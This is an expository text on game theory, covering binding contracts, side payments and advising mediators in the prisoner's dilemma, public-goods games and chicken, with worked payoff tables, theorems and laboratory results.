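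For the converse, the payoffs under any contract are averages of cells in the table, so they are feasible. The other players, acting together, can be treated as a single opponent trying to keep player i's payoff down. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that i has a strategy, possibly mixed, that secures vᵢ against anything they do. If i would get less than vᵢ when everyone signs, i would rather refuse and play that strategy, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to sign.

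In the variant game, the payoffs that satisfy the theorem fill a triangle with corners (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). To reach (5, 1), the contract has Row defect alone five times in six and Column defect alone once in six. Column gets 1 on average whether it signs or refuses, so signing is still an equilibrium. On the standard table, contracts can reach every feasible point where both players get at least 1. The theorem does not determine which of these points the players reach, and players who can also pay each other may fight hard over the terms.

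It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will sign. The clause covering two or more refusals can say anything, but only because Nash equilibrium requires just that no player can gain by deviating alone. Two players who refuse together may do well, and there may be another equilibrium in which nobody signs.

With three or more players, a contract can also punish a refuser more harshly than the same players could without a contract, because it can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two punishers each show heads or tails while the refuser makes one of two bets. One bet pays 1 unless both show heads, and the other pays 1 unless both show tails. If both punishers copy the toss of one coin, either bet wins half the time. If they toss separate coins, they can at best limit the refuser to winning three-quarters of the time.

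Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, trace this set of outcomes to Myerson's textbook and ask when it contains only one outcome. They prove that this happens only in games where, after a suitable rescaling of payoffs, one outcome has a higher total payoff than any other and each player can guarantee their own payoff from it by playing their part. Any other outcome has a lower total, so at least one player would get less than they could guarantee and would refuse to take part. A contract therefore can't change anything in such a game. The prisoner's dilemma is far from this case, because with the standard payoffs the players can guarantee themselves a total of 2, while mutual cooperation yields 4.

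### What the enforcer needs

The theorem assumes that players who sign a contract will play as it specifies. Narahari gives three reasons why they might not. The enforcer may be unable to see what the players do, the available sanctions may be too weak, or the contract may require a player to give up a right that nobody can sign away.

**Sanctions.** Most enforcers cannot force a player to keep an agreement, but they can penalise a breach. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) calculates how large the penalty must be when a defector forfeits a fixed amount that nobody else receives. To make cooperation dominant, the forfeit must exceed the most that a player can gain by defecting, and then nobody ever pays it. On the standard table, that gain is always 1, so any forfeit above 1 is enough. In the variant, a defector gains 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so the forfeit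 must be above 4.

A forfeit that is too small can still change the game. With a forfeit of 2 in the variant, a lone defector gets 4 and two defectors get −1 each. The payoffs then have the order of chicken, so each player wants to defect only if the other cooperates. In Fligler's example, two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 6 each, a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator gets 1. A forfeit of 3 turns this into a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, because defecting against a defector still gives 3 instead of 1. Fligler's contract sets the forfeit at 6, which removes the mutual-defection equilibrium.

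**Visibility.** If the enforcer detects only some defections, the expected forfeit shrinks in proportion. On the standard table, a forfeit of 10 deters defection only if the enforcer catches more than one defector in ten. If the enforcer never sees the players' actions, no forfeit is large enough, and the contract has no more force than a promise.

**Rights.** Some promises are not legally binding even when everyone can see the breach and the offender could pay. In *The Right to Quit Work*, Müller and Schmitz (2020) discuss the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court put freedom of contract ahead of a worker's right to leave in 1897 but reversed itself in 1905. Courts also will not order people to perform personal services. In the English case of Lumley v. Wagner (1852), the court would not make the soprano Johanna Wagner sing at the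 opera house that had engaged her, although it could forbid her to sing at a rival one. In *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel point out that most labor contracts let employees leave after signing.

A player with such a right can reconsider when it is time to act. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player will defect, and a partner who foresees this will not sign a contract to cooperate. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) gives an example from India, where the law restricted layoffs. An employer and a worker might both have liked a contract with very high pay and dismissal without notice, but people did not typically sign such contracts because the courts would have treated them as invalid.

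These obstacles can interact. In Müller and Schmitz's model, an employer hires a worker who can put effort into making a later task easier, but the employer cannot see this effort. The worker has no money, so the employer cannot fine them if the preparation fails. If workers can waive the right to quit, the employer may write a contract that punishes failure with an inefficiently large amount of work. If they cannot waive it, the amount of work is efficient, but motivating effort is more expensive and the employer sometimes does not try. Either rule can produce the larger total gain, so stronger enforcement is not always better when the enforcer can see only part of what the players do.

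### Staying out while others sign

According to the Coase theorem, voluntary agreements produce efficient outcomes if enforcing them costs nothing. Dixit and Olson (1997; journal version 2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this overlooks that participation is also voluntary. Each person first decides independently whether to join the negotiations, and only those who join can then bargain with one another.

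In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model contract negotiation among players who, when they face several equilibria, avoid those that are worse for all of them. The outcome is always efficient with two players, but with more than two and voluntary participation, every remaining equilibrium can be inefficient. When one player walks away from a larger group, the others can still sign a contract with each other, whereas in a two-person negotiation the other player has nobody left to sign with.

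One of their examples, which Okada (2018) restates in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, has four players with M dollars each. Every dollar a player contributes to a public good is worth 40 cents to each of the four, whether or not they contribute. Contributing nothing is the dominant choice, and it leaves everyone with M. If all four sign a contract to contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 4M = 1.6M.

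Now suppose one player stays out. Each dollar that one of the other three contributes is worth $1.20 to those three together, so they still gain by signing a contract among themselves to contribute everything. Each of them then gets 1.2M. The outsider gets the same 1.2M from the public good and also keeps M, for a total of 2.2M. This is more than the 1.6M from signing, so a player who expects the other three to sign prefers to stay out.

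McEvoy's *Not It* gives the general rule for identical players who each either contribute or do not. If contributing costs c and gives every player b, a group gains from its own contributions only if it has at least c/b members. In the four-player example, c/b is 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group is three. Members leave any larger group because the rest will still contribute without them. No one leaves a group of exactly the minimum size, because the others would then stop contributing. The more valuable the contributions are relative to their cost, the smaller this minimum is, and the more players can free-ride.

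McEvoy tested the rule with groups of ten who watched one another join or opt out in real time. If too few joined, nobody contributed or paid. In theory, players should race to opt out first and leave the last few to join. A coalition formed in 96% of 52 trials when three members were enough, but in only 62% of trials when six were needed and free riders gained more relative to members. Most first movers opted out in the six-member version, as the theory predicts, but most joined in the three-member version. Coalitions failed because too many subjects opted out, which the theory does not predict.

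Dixit and Olson found equilibria ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their public-goods model, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) tested their game in the laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than Dixit and Olson had predicted, especially large groups. Letting subjects talk beforehand made little difference.

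An all-or-nothing clause, under which the four players' contract takes effect only if all of them sign, removes the temptation to stay out. A lone refuser then gets M instead of 2.2M, which is less than the 1.6M from signing. M is each player's security level, so this is the same punishment as in the theorem's proof. Fligler describes signing as strictly dominant, but it is only weakly dominant, because if anyone else refuses, the contract is void and a signer gets the same as a refuser. Both everyone signing and nobody signing are therefore equilibria.

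The clause also requires that everyone be able to sign the same contract. *Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) studies players who can contract only in pairs, along the links of a network, when everyone's actions are verifiable and outsiders enforce payments. Its main result is that, with a well-designed procedure for forming the contracts, these separate agreements can account for effects on players outside each pair.

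### Threats that the signers would rather drop

If one of the four players refuses despite the all-or-nothing clause, the other three can either carry out their threat and get M each, or write a new contract among themselves and get 1.2M each. All three prefer the new contract. If they agree to replace the old contract, none of them has a reason to ask a court to enforce it. A player who foresees this can refuse and expect 2.2M.

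Whether the clause works therefore depends on when the players can write contracts. In Myerson's game, they decide whether to sign a finished contract that includes the punishments, and they cannot revise it before they play. In Dixit and Olson's game, they negotiate after seeing who turned up, so they cannot commit in advance to punish someone who stays away. Dixit and Olson's order of moves seems closer to most real negotiations, where the people who draft an agreement can revise it.

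One response is to allow only punishments that the punishers would choose anyway. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, by Celik and Peters, adopts this restriction, so a firm in its model cannot cut its price to zero merely to punish another firm for refusing to join a cartel. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that such limits shrink the set of outcomes an intermediary can sustain.

The two-player contract in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test because the punishment is defection, which is the lone signer's best choice anyway. But the contract remains open to renegotiation. Suppose Row turns down the contract worth (2, 2) on the standard table. Both players can see before they play that they will get (1, 1) without a new agreement. Row might then offer a contract worth (2.4, 1.2), under which both cooperate 60% of the time and Row defects alone the other 40%. Column gains by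 accepting, so Row may get better terms by refusing the original contract.

The threat to exclude anyone who refuses to take part has the same weakness. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they would buy the good cable and gain 8 each. If family A refuses to take part, family B can buy a cable alone and keep A off it. But once the cable is in place, B gains by selling A access. If they split the gain from access equally, B ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable or 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so B buys the poor one. A then gets 10, more than the 8 from joining. If both families refuse, there is no cable and both get 0, so the decision to take part is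 a game of chicken.

This example has only two players, but they can make a new deal after one of them has acted, which players in Ellingsen and Paltseva's model can't do. It also assumes that family A can ignore all offers until the cable is built, and that by staying out A gives up the chance to make a binding offer of its own first. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider this last assumption debatable.

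Okada argues that renegotiation can also remove the inefficiency. When three of the four players have signed and one has stayed out, the four payoffs add up to 5.8M, while full contributions would yield 6.4M. All four can gain by bringing the outsider in. If they use payments between players to share the extra 0.6M equally, the outsider gets 2.35M and the others get 1.35M each, so the outcome is efficient but rewards the player who held out.

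In Okada's full model, players who have stayed out can join in any later round, and the current contract stays in force until the players agree on a new one. He considers equilibria in which behavior depends only on who has joined and which contract is in force. If the chance that negotiations break off after each round is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately. Under a further condition on the gains to larger groups, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of this kind. These results support Coase's conclusion only where players can keep negotiating long enough before they have to act.

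Real people may also be more willing to carry out the threat than these models assume. Okada cites a 2009 experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. Subjects were reluctant to go ahead if anyone stayed out, and about 75% of the institutions that succeeded included all four members. If players dislike free riders enough to give up money to stop them, their true payoffs differ from the monetary ones, and the signers may not want to drop an all-or-nothing clause.

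## Side payments and the contest over a contract's terms

A contract can leave players free to choose their actions while attaching money to those choices. A side payment is a transfer between players that depends on what they do in the game, such as a donor's pledge to match what others give to a charity. If one player loses less by cooperating than the other gains, some payment will leave both better off.

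### Coase's argument

Ronald Coase made this case in 1960 with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose straying is worth 50 to the rancher and does 80 in damage to the crops. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher between 50 and 80 to keep them in. If the law forbids straying, the rancher will offer at most 50 for permission, and the farmer will refuse. The cattle stay in either way, and the law affects only who ends up richer.

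According to Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, the argument requires well-defined property rights, costless bargaining and full information on both sides. It also requires enforcement, since a rancher who has taken the money could let the cattle out again. In Coase's story only the rancher chooses what to do with the cattle, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players act and each wants to influence the other.

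### When both players can make promises

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) examines what happens when both players can offer side payments. Before the game, each player promises to pay the other amounts that can depend on both players' actions. Both players see the promises, a court enforces them, and making them costs nothing.

In their main example, two people can each supply one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and the whole table is a prisoner's dilemma:

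| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row holds back** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one contributes, the contributor now gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Holding back is then never better than contributing, so mutual contribution is an equilibrium. This looks like Coase's bargain, with each player paying the other.

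But Row can do better with different promises. Row promises to hand Column's 2 straight back if Row contributes, and to pay Column 1.2 if Column contributes while Row holds back. With Column's promise unchanged, the table becomes:

| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row holds back** | 2.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Holding back is now Row's dominant strategy. Column can foresee this and contributes to get a payoff of 0.2. Row gets 2.8 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

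Row can use the same trick against any promises Column makes, by refunding them all and then paying Column just over 1 to contribute alone. Each player can therefore always secure nearly 3. Since their total never exceeds 4, at least one of them gets 2 or less under any pair of promises, and that player would want to change their promises. So no fixed pair of promises is stable, and in any equilibrium at least one player would have to randomize over promises.

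Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could guarantee if nobody else could make promises. They show that, with two players, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when a promise stage is added if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. By the refund trick, an outcome that was not an equilibrium before must also meet this condition to become one.

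In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, Row can defect and pay Column P − S to cooperate, which leaves Row with about T − (P − S). This is more than R whenever T − R is greater than P − S, that is, whenever a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than they lose by cooperating against a defector. In that case, mutual cooperation can't survive. The public-good table meets this condition, since the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.

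On the standard table both are 1, and mutual cooperation can only just be sustained. Suppose each player promises to pay 1 if the other cooperates, and Row considers switching to a different promise. If Row ends up cooperating with probability p, Column can get at least 1 + p by defecting. The two payoffs add up to at most 3 + p, so Row can't get more than 2, which it already gets from mutual cooperation.

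Promises of payment can also move players away from an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on the game of chicken. If Row swerves and Column drives on, the payoffs are (1, 2), the highest total. If Row drives on and Column swerves, they are (2, 0). Both outcomes are equilibria. Suppose Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column drives on. Row would then get −19 in that outcome, which is worse than the −10 from a crash, so Row is certain to drive on and Column has to swerve. Compared with the efficient equilibrium, Row gains 1 and Column loses 2, and Row never pays the 20.

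With three or more players, this kind of manipulation is harder. Suppose Column promises to pay a penalty for departing from the agreed play. With only two players, the penalty goes to Row, who can return it when bribing Column to depart. With a third player, Column can promise the penalty to that player instead, and Row would have to cover it out of Row's own payoff. Jackson and Wilkie found that in games with at least three players, every equilibrium in pure strategies survives the promise stage, including the inefficient ones. The players can also support efficient outcomes that everyone prefers to such an equilibrium, but the promises don't guarantee them.

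The failure with two players is striking because the usual obstacles to bargaining are absent from the model. The players know everything, and their promises are free and binding. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that how people propose and accept contracts matters, and that we should expect institutions, such as limits on the contracts people may write, to emerge where free promising fails.

### Consent and small steps

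In Jackson and Wilkie's game, Column cannot refuse Row's promises, even ones that leave Column worse off. In *Efficient equilibrium side contracts* (2003), Yamada lets players make binding offers about both what they will pay and which payments they will accept or reject. When these two-way agreements depend on each other, any actions that maximize the total payoff can be played in equilibrium. In *Alternate contracts for side payments* (2005), Yamada finds that two players can sustain efficient outcomes of a certain type more often when they take turns making offers than when they make promises simultaneously.

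Geffner and colleagues show why consent matters with this table:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Column prefers A whatever Row does, so both play A and get 0, although their payoffs at (B, B) would total 7. If Row promises Column slightly more than 1 if they play (B, B), Column's best response to B becomes B. Row has no reason to offer more, so Column would end up with about −2, less than the original 0.

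A rollback vote fixes this by letting either player cancel all the promises after they are made and return to the original game. Row promises to pay Column 6 at (B, B), which makes the payoffs there (4, 3), and Column would vote to cancel if Row promised anything else. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out whatever had happened before. But Geffner and colleagues point out that players can rarely void each other's binding contracts.

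Their alternative is to build up the promises in small steps. In each round, every player can add binding promises to pay others or to destroy some of their own payoff, up to a small limit for each outcome. Another round follows only if everyone votes for it. With a limit of 1, Row adds 1 to the promise for (B, B) in each of six rounds, until the payoffs are (4, 3). If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both play A. This threat remains credible in every round because a player who deviates alone from (A, A) loses 2, and one round of promises is too small to break that equilibrium.

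The general theorem covers any finite game with a "non-degenerate" equilibrium, roughly one that persists when payoffs change slightly. If a division of the highest possible total payoff gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some positive limit on each round's promises, the step-by-step procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division.

The players don't have to pay each other if some outcome is already better for everyone. On the standard table, suppose the limit is 0.25 and, in each of four rounds, each player promises to destroy another 0.25 of their own payoff if they defect alone. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 2, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the players can use it to punish anyone who breaks off the process.

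The condition on the starting equilibrium is there because a single small promise can destroy some equilibria. In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, both players get 5 in an equilibrium where Row is indifferent between two actions. Row promises to destroy a tiny amount at that outcome and to pay Column a tiny amount at another. This makes Row's second action dominant and leaves Column with 2.

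In practice, the players might not carry out the punishment. After a small departure from the plan, both could still gain by continuing, and ending the process is a best response for each player only because they expect the other to end it too. Players who can talk may prefer to forgive the departure, just as signers of an all-or-nothing contract may prefer to write a new one. The theorem also allows many divisions of the gains, and the players can disagree about which to choose. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split. They acknowledge that proving a good equilibrium exists does not prove that players will reach it.

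### Rewards and penalties

Another way to prevent the contest is to restrict what players can promise. In the compensation mechanism, which the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994, each player can only offer the other a reward for cooperating. Both see the offers and then play the game. With the payoffs in Jackson and Wilkie's public-good table, a reward of 2 from each player supports mutual contribution, because Row can no longer promise to give back Column's reward. Jackson and Wilkie object that players would want to make other kinds of promises if they could, so the mechanism works only if somebody enforces the restriction.

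Players could instead promise to pay a penalty to the other for defecting alone. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, worked out exactly which amounts of each kind make mutual cooperation possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Applied to the symmetric tables already described, Qin's conditions give these amounts for each player:

| Game | Rewards that work | Penalties that work |
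|---|---|---|
| Standard table | exactly 1 | from 1 to 2 |
| Public-good table | exactly 2 | exactly 2 |
| Variant where a lone defector gets 6 | none | none |

A penalty must be at least T − R to deter the player who promised it. It also cannot exceed R − S, the harm that defection does to the other player. If Row promises a penalty of 2.5 on the standard table, Column gets 2.5 from being exploited, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Row normally keeps Column from promising too small a penalty by threatening to defect in response, but Column would now welcome that defection. In the variant, the minimum is 4 and the maximum is 2, so no penalty works. Neither device can work unless mutual cooperation has at least as high a total payoff as one player exploiting the other.

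With unequal payoffs, there are also games where only rewards work and games where only penalties do. Players pay rewards when both cooperate, so unequal rewards change how they divide the gains. A player who pays far more than they receive may then prefer mutual defection. Nobody pays penalties when both cooperate, so penalties leave the payoffs from cooperation unchanged.

Qin's lower limit is the breaching party's profit, which courts award as disgorgement, and the upper limit is the victim's loss, which they award as expectation damages. Common-law courts refuse to enforce agreed sums that appear to exceed the actual harm. Qin presents the result as support for penalty clauses, but the amounts that sustain cooperation between these players never exceed the harm, so the courts' rule would not prevent it.

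The upper limit exists only because the victim receives the money. In Fligler's contract, nobody receives the defector's forfeit, so no player can profit from being exploited, and the forfeit can be as large as the signers like. This also simplifies contracts among many players, because they don't have to decide how to divide each penalty. When mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, Fligler's forfeits also prevent groups from gaining by defecting together, even if the members can share the proceeds.

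Large penalties can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. In *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, Dubey and Sahi (2024) point out that any combination of pure strategies becomes an equilibrium if each player must pay enough for departing from it. They therefore consider only "transparent" agreements, in which players promise payments solely for outcomes that actually occur. They argue that such promises are more credible because the players see the court enforce them.

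This requirement rules out steady mutual cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Payments at the cooperative outcome would have to give each player at least T, but the total there is only 2R, less than the 2T needed. On the standard table, the players could still agree that Row defects, Column cooperates and Row pays Column 1, for payoffs of (2, 1). The requirement seems too strict where players can deposit money in advance. Qin notes that performance bonds and escrow accounts, held by a neutral third party, are standard in construction and real estate.

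### Laboratory tests

James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested the compensation mechanism in 1999 on an unequal prisoner's dilemma. The first player's payoffs were T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and the second player's were 11, 7, 4 and 0. In theory, the first player should offer the second 4 to cooperate, and the second should offer the first 3, which leaves both indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Since subjects could offer only whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 were also an equilibrium, and these make cooperation strictly dominant. Subjects cooperated 26% of the time without offers and 50% with them, according to Charness and colleagues.

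Charness and colleagues then studied three games where coordination was harder. In the first, mutual cooperation paid (40, 52), mutual defection paid (28, 24), and a lone defector got 52 or 60 while the other player got 8. Offers of 12 from the first player and 16 from the second change the payoffs to:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
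| **First defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

This is a stag hunt, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium once the offers are in place.

The experiment had nine sessions with 16 participants each, most of them graduate students or undergraduates with high grades. For each game, subjects could make offers in two sessions and could not in the third. They played 25 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner from a group of four each time. The cooperation rates were:

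| | Without offers | With offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The size of the offers mattered, so the increase in cooperation didn't come merely from giving subjects a chance to signal goodwill. About 68% of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the game that followed, and subjects cooperated much more after these pairs than after others. They cooperated less when an offer only just compensated the other player for not defecting. Such an offer leaves the recipient indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Charness and colleagues compare it to offering someone nothing in a bargaining game, since the recipient can punish the stingy player without losing anything.

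Results still fell well short of the theory. Among pairs of offers that fitted an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, both players cooperated 54% of the time in the first game, 60% in the second and 29% in the third. The terms also affected the results in ways the theory does not predict. In the first game, both players cooperated after 77% of such pairs when the two offers were equal, but after only 40% when the offers widened the gap between the players' payoffs.

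These experiments support Varian's mechanism but do not test Jackson and Wilkie's objection, because subjects could only offer rewards for cooperation. They could not promise to refund the other player's reward or make their own cooperation more expensive. The high cooperation rates therefore show what players do with a limited set of promises chosen for them.

People may also reject terms that are profitable but unequal. In *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, one party could offer another a payment to avoid a costly contest. In theory, responders should accept binding offers that strongly favor the proposer. Binding offers reduced conflict and were more equal than predicted, but responders still rejected 30% of them.

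### Conditions that a contract cannot distinguish

A side payment can depend only on what the enforcer can check. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, consider two firms that use AI agents to develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can verify effort, both may still choose low effort even though high effort would be better for both. In that case, the contract moves them from a very bad equilibrium to a mediocre one.

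Huang and colleagues prove that when contracts must treat different circumstances alike, even though the best actions differ between them, self-interested players lose some of the possible total payoff on average, whatever contract they use. The theorem assumes that under every available contract there is some chance of circumstances where no efficient outcome is an equilibrium, and an average loss follows almost immediately from this. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often real contracts fit the assumption. They accept that the assumption fails if contracts can cover every circumstance or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

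One proposal is that players should also care about one another. In this model, each player maximizes their own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. On the standard table, cooperation becomes dominant when λ is above 1, meaning that each player values the other's dollar at more than half of their own. Players who care enough can adapt to circumstances that a contract can't mention, if they can observe those circumstances. Simulations with AI agents also supported combining contracts with this kind of concern.

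Concern for others makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria too, as there can be in games where the players' interests coincide. Players who don't care about others can also exploit those who do, so Huang and colleagues argue that agents need a way to verify each other's motives.

### Private information about values

Coase's farmer and rancher both know how much the straying cattle harm the farmer and benefit the rancher. Suppose instead that only the farmer knows the damage to the crops, v, and only the rancher knows the benefit from straying, c. The two values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The cattle should stay in whenever v is greater than c. But the farmer can hope to pay less by understating the damage, and the rancher can hope to receive more by overstating the benefit. Some worthwhile deals will fail because one of them misstates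 their value by too much.

One can remove the incentive to bluff, but only with outside money. If the farmer pays c whenever there is a deal, understating the damage cannot lower the payment and can only lose a deal worth having. For the same reason, the rancher should receive v. Since v is greater than c whenever they make a deal, someone else has to provide the difference. That difference is the entire gain from the deal, which averages 1/6 over all possible values. Charging both parties an entry fee will not cover it, because a farmer with almost no damage has little to gain from bargaining and would stay away.

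Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure avoids this problem. Suppose two parties have independent private values, their possible values overlap so that neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile, and both can walk away. Then no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. In the farmer's case, the best procedure produces a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. It achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains, and the parties make a deal in 9/32 of cases, although a deal is worthwhile in half.

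The obstacle disappears if both parties know that a deal is worthwhile, even though they don't know each other's exact values. If the damage were always between 2 and 3 and the rancher's benefit between 0 and 1, a fixed payment of 1.5 would suit them both. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can likewise agree on a fixed reward for cooperating if they know that it will be at least what a player loses by cooperating and at most what the other player gains.

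## Mediators who only give advice

Contracts and side payments do nothing if nobody can see what the players do or penalize those who break their word. An advising mediator needs neither power. It sends each player a private recommendation that the player is free to ignore, and it does not change the payoffs. Advice can only change what a player expects the others to do, so it works only if the players want to follow it.

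### Obedience constraints

The mediator announces a correlated strategy in advance, uses it to draw one combination of actions, and tells each player only their own part. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls the strategy a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator draws action aᵢ for player i and the combination a₋ᵢ for everyone else. Then for every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

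Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the combinations a₋ᵢ. These are the obedience constraints. The bracket is what player i gains by obeying instead of playing bᵢ when the others play a₋ᵢ. If one divides the whole sum by the probability that i hears the recommendation aᵢ, the weights become i's beliefs about the others after hearing it.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these constraints. The players choose independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' choices from a recommendation, and each is already making a best response. The constraints are linear in the probabilities, so averages of Nash equilibria also satisfy them, and finding the best correlated equilibrium is a linear program, which computers solve easily.

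In Aumann's original version, from 1974, the players observe related events instead of hearing from an adviser. For example, chance picks A, B or C with equal probability, one player learns only whether it was A, and the other learns only whether it was C. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain why it is enough to study recommendations. We can replace whatever a player observes with a recommendation to take the action the player would have chosen after observing it. A player who wanted to choose an action after each of several signals still wants to choose it when told only the recommendation.

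Aumann's 1987 paper derives correlated equilibrium from rationality. Suppose the players start from the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including one another's choices, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes their expected payoff given what they know. The resulting pattern of play is then a correlated equilibrium, with or without a mediator. Unlike Nash equilibrium, this doesn't require the players to know one another's strategies, but the shared starting probabilities are a strong assumption. The equilibrium may also not be a good one, so a mediator can still be useful for guiding the players to a better one.

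### Private advice in a game of chicken

Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, works through an example that he adapted from Aumann. With its actions relabeled, it is a game of chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without help, the players have two equilibria in which one drives on and the other swerves, and a third in which each drives on with probability 1/2 and gets 2.5 on average. If they instead follow a coin toss that both can see, each gets 3 on average. Row drives on and Column swerves after heads, and they switch roles after tails. A player who swerved when it was their turn to drive on would get 4 instead of 5, and one who drove on when it was their turn to swerve would crash and get 0 instead of 1.

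A mediator can give them 10/3 each, or about 3.33. It puts probability 1/3 on each of the three cells other than the crash and tells each driver privately what to do. Row then reasons as follows:

- If the advice is to drive on, Column's advice must be to swerve. Driving on pays 5 and swerving pays 4, so Row obeys.
- If the advice is to swerve, Column is equally likely to swerve or to drive on. Swerving pays (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and driving on pays (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so Row has no reason to disobey.

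The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. The mediator improves on the coin by sometimes telling both drivers to swerve. Neither driver would follow that advice if they knew the other had received it too.

The mediator can remove Row's indifference in the second case, which looks fragile, with little loss of payoff. If the mediator's advice has both drivers swerve with probability 0.3 and each drive on alone with probability 0.35, a driver told to swerve strictly prefers to obey, and each driver still gets 3.3 on average.

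### Why no advice does better

Let s be the probability that both swerve, r that Row drives on alone, c that Column drives on alone, and k that they crash. The four obedience constraints reduce to:

- Row's advice is to drive on: r ≥ k.
- Row's advice is to swerve: c ≥ s.
- Column's advice is to drive on: c ≥ k.
- Column's advice is to swerve: r ≥ s.

Narahari maximizes the total payoff, 8s + 6r + 6c, subject to these constraints. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total equals 6 + 2s − 6k. Since s cannot exceed r or c, it is at most 1/3, and k is at least 0. The total is therefore at most 6⅔, and only the equal split over three cells, s = r = c = 1/3, reaches it. The payoffs (4, 4) are out of reach because both players would have to swerve every time, making s = 1 and c = 0, which breaks the constraint c ≥ s.

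Myerson proves that advice the drivers are willing to follow cannot give them an expected total above 6⅔. Whenever a player is advised to swerve, his proof adds to that player's payoff 2/3 of what they gain by swerving instead of driving on. If the advice satisfies the obedience constraints, these additions are never negative on average, so the expected adjusted total is at least as large as the real one. When both swerve, each loses 1 by obeying, and the adjusted payoffs are 3⅓ each. When one drives on alone, the driver who swerves gains 1 by obeying, and the adjusted payoffs are 5 and 1⅔. The adjusted total is 6⅔ in both cases and 0 in a crash, so no mixture of the four cells can exceed 6⅔. A binding contract could give the drivers a total of 8, so leaving them free to disobey lowers the highest possible total by 1⅓.

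### What the players must not know, and when

Suppose Row can secretly see Column's advice. Row then drives on whenever Column is advised to swerve, including when both were advised to swerve. Row's average payoff rises from 10/3 to 11/3, and Column's falls to 7/3. Column can do nothing about this even after finding out, because swerving is the best response to a driver who is certain to drive on.

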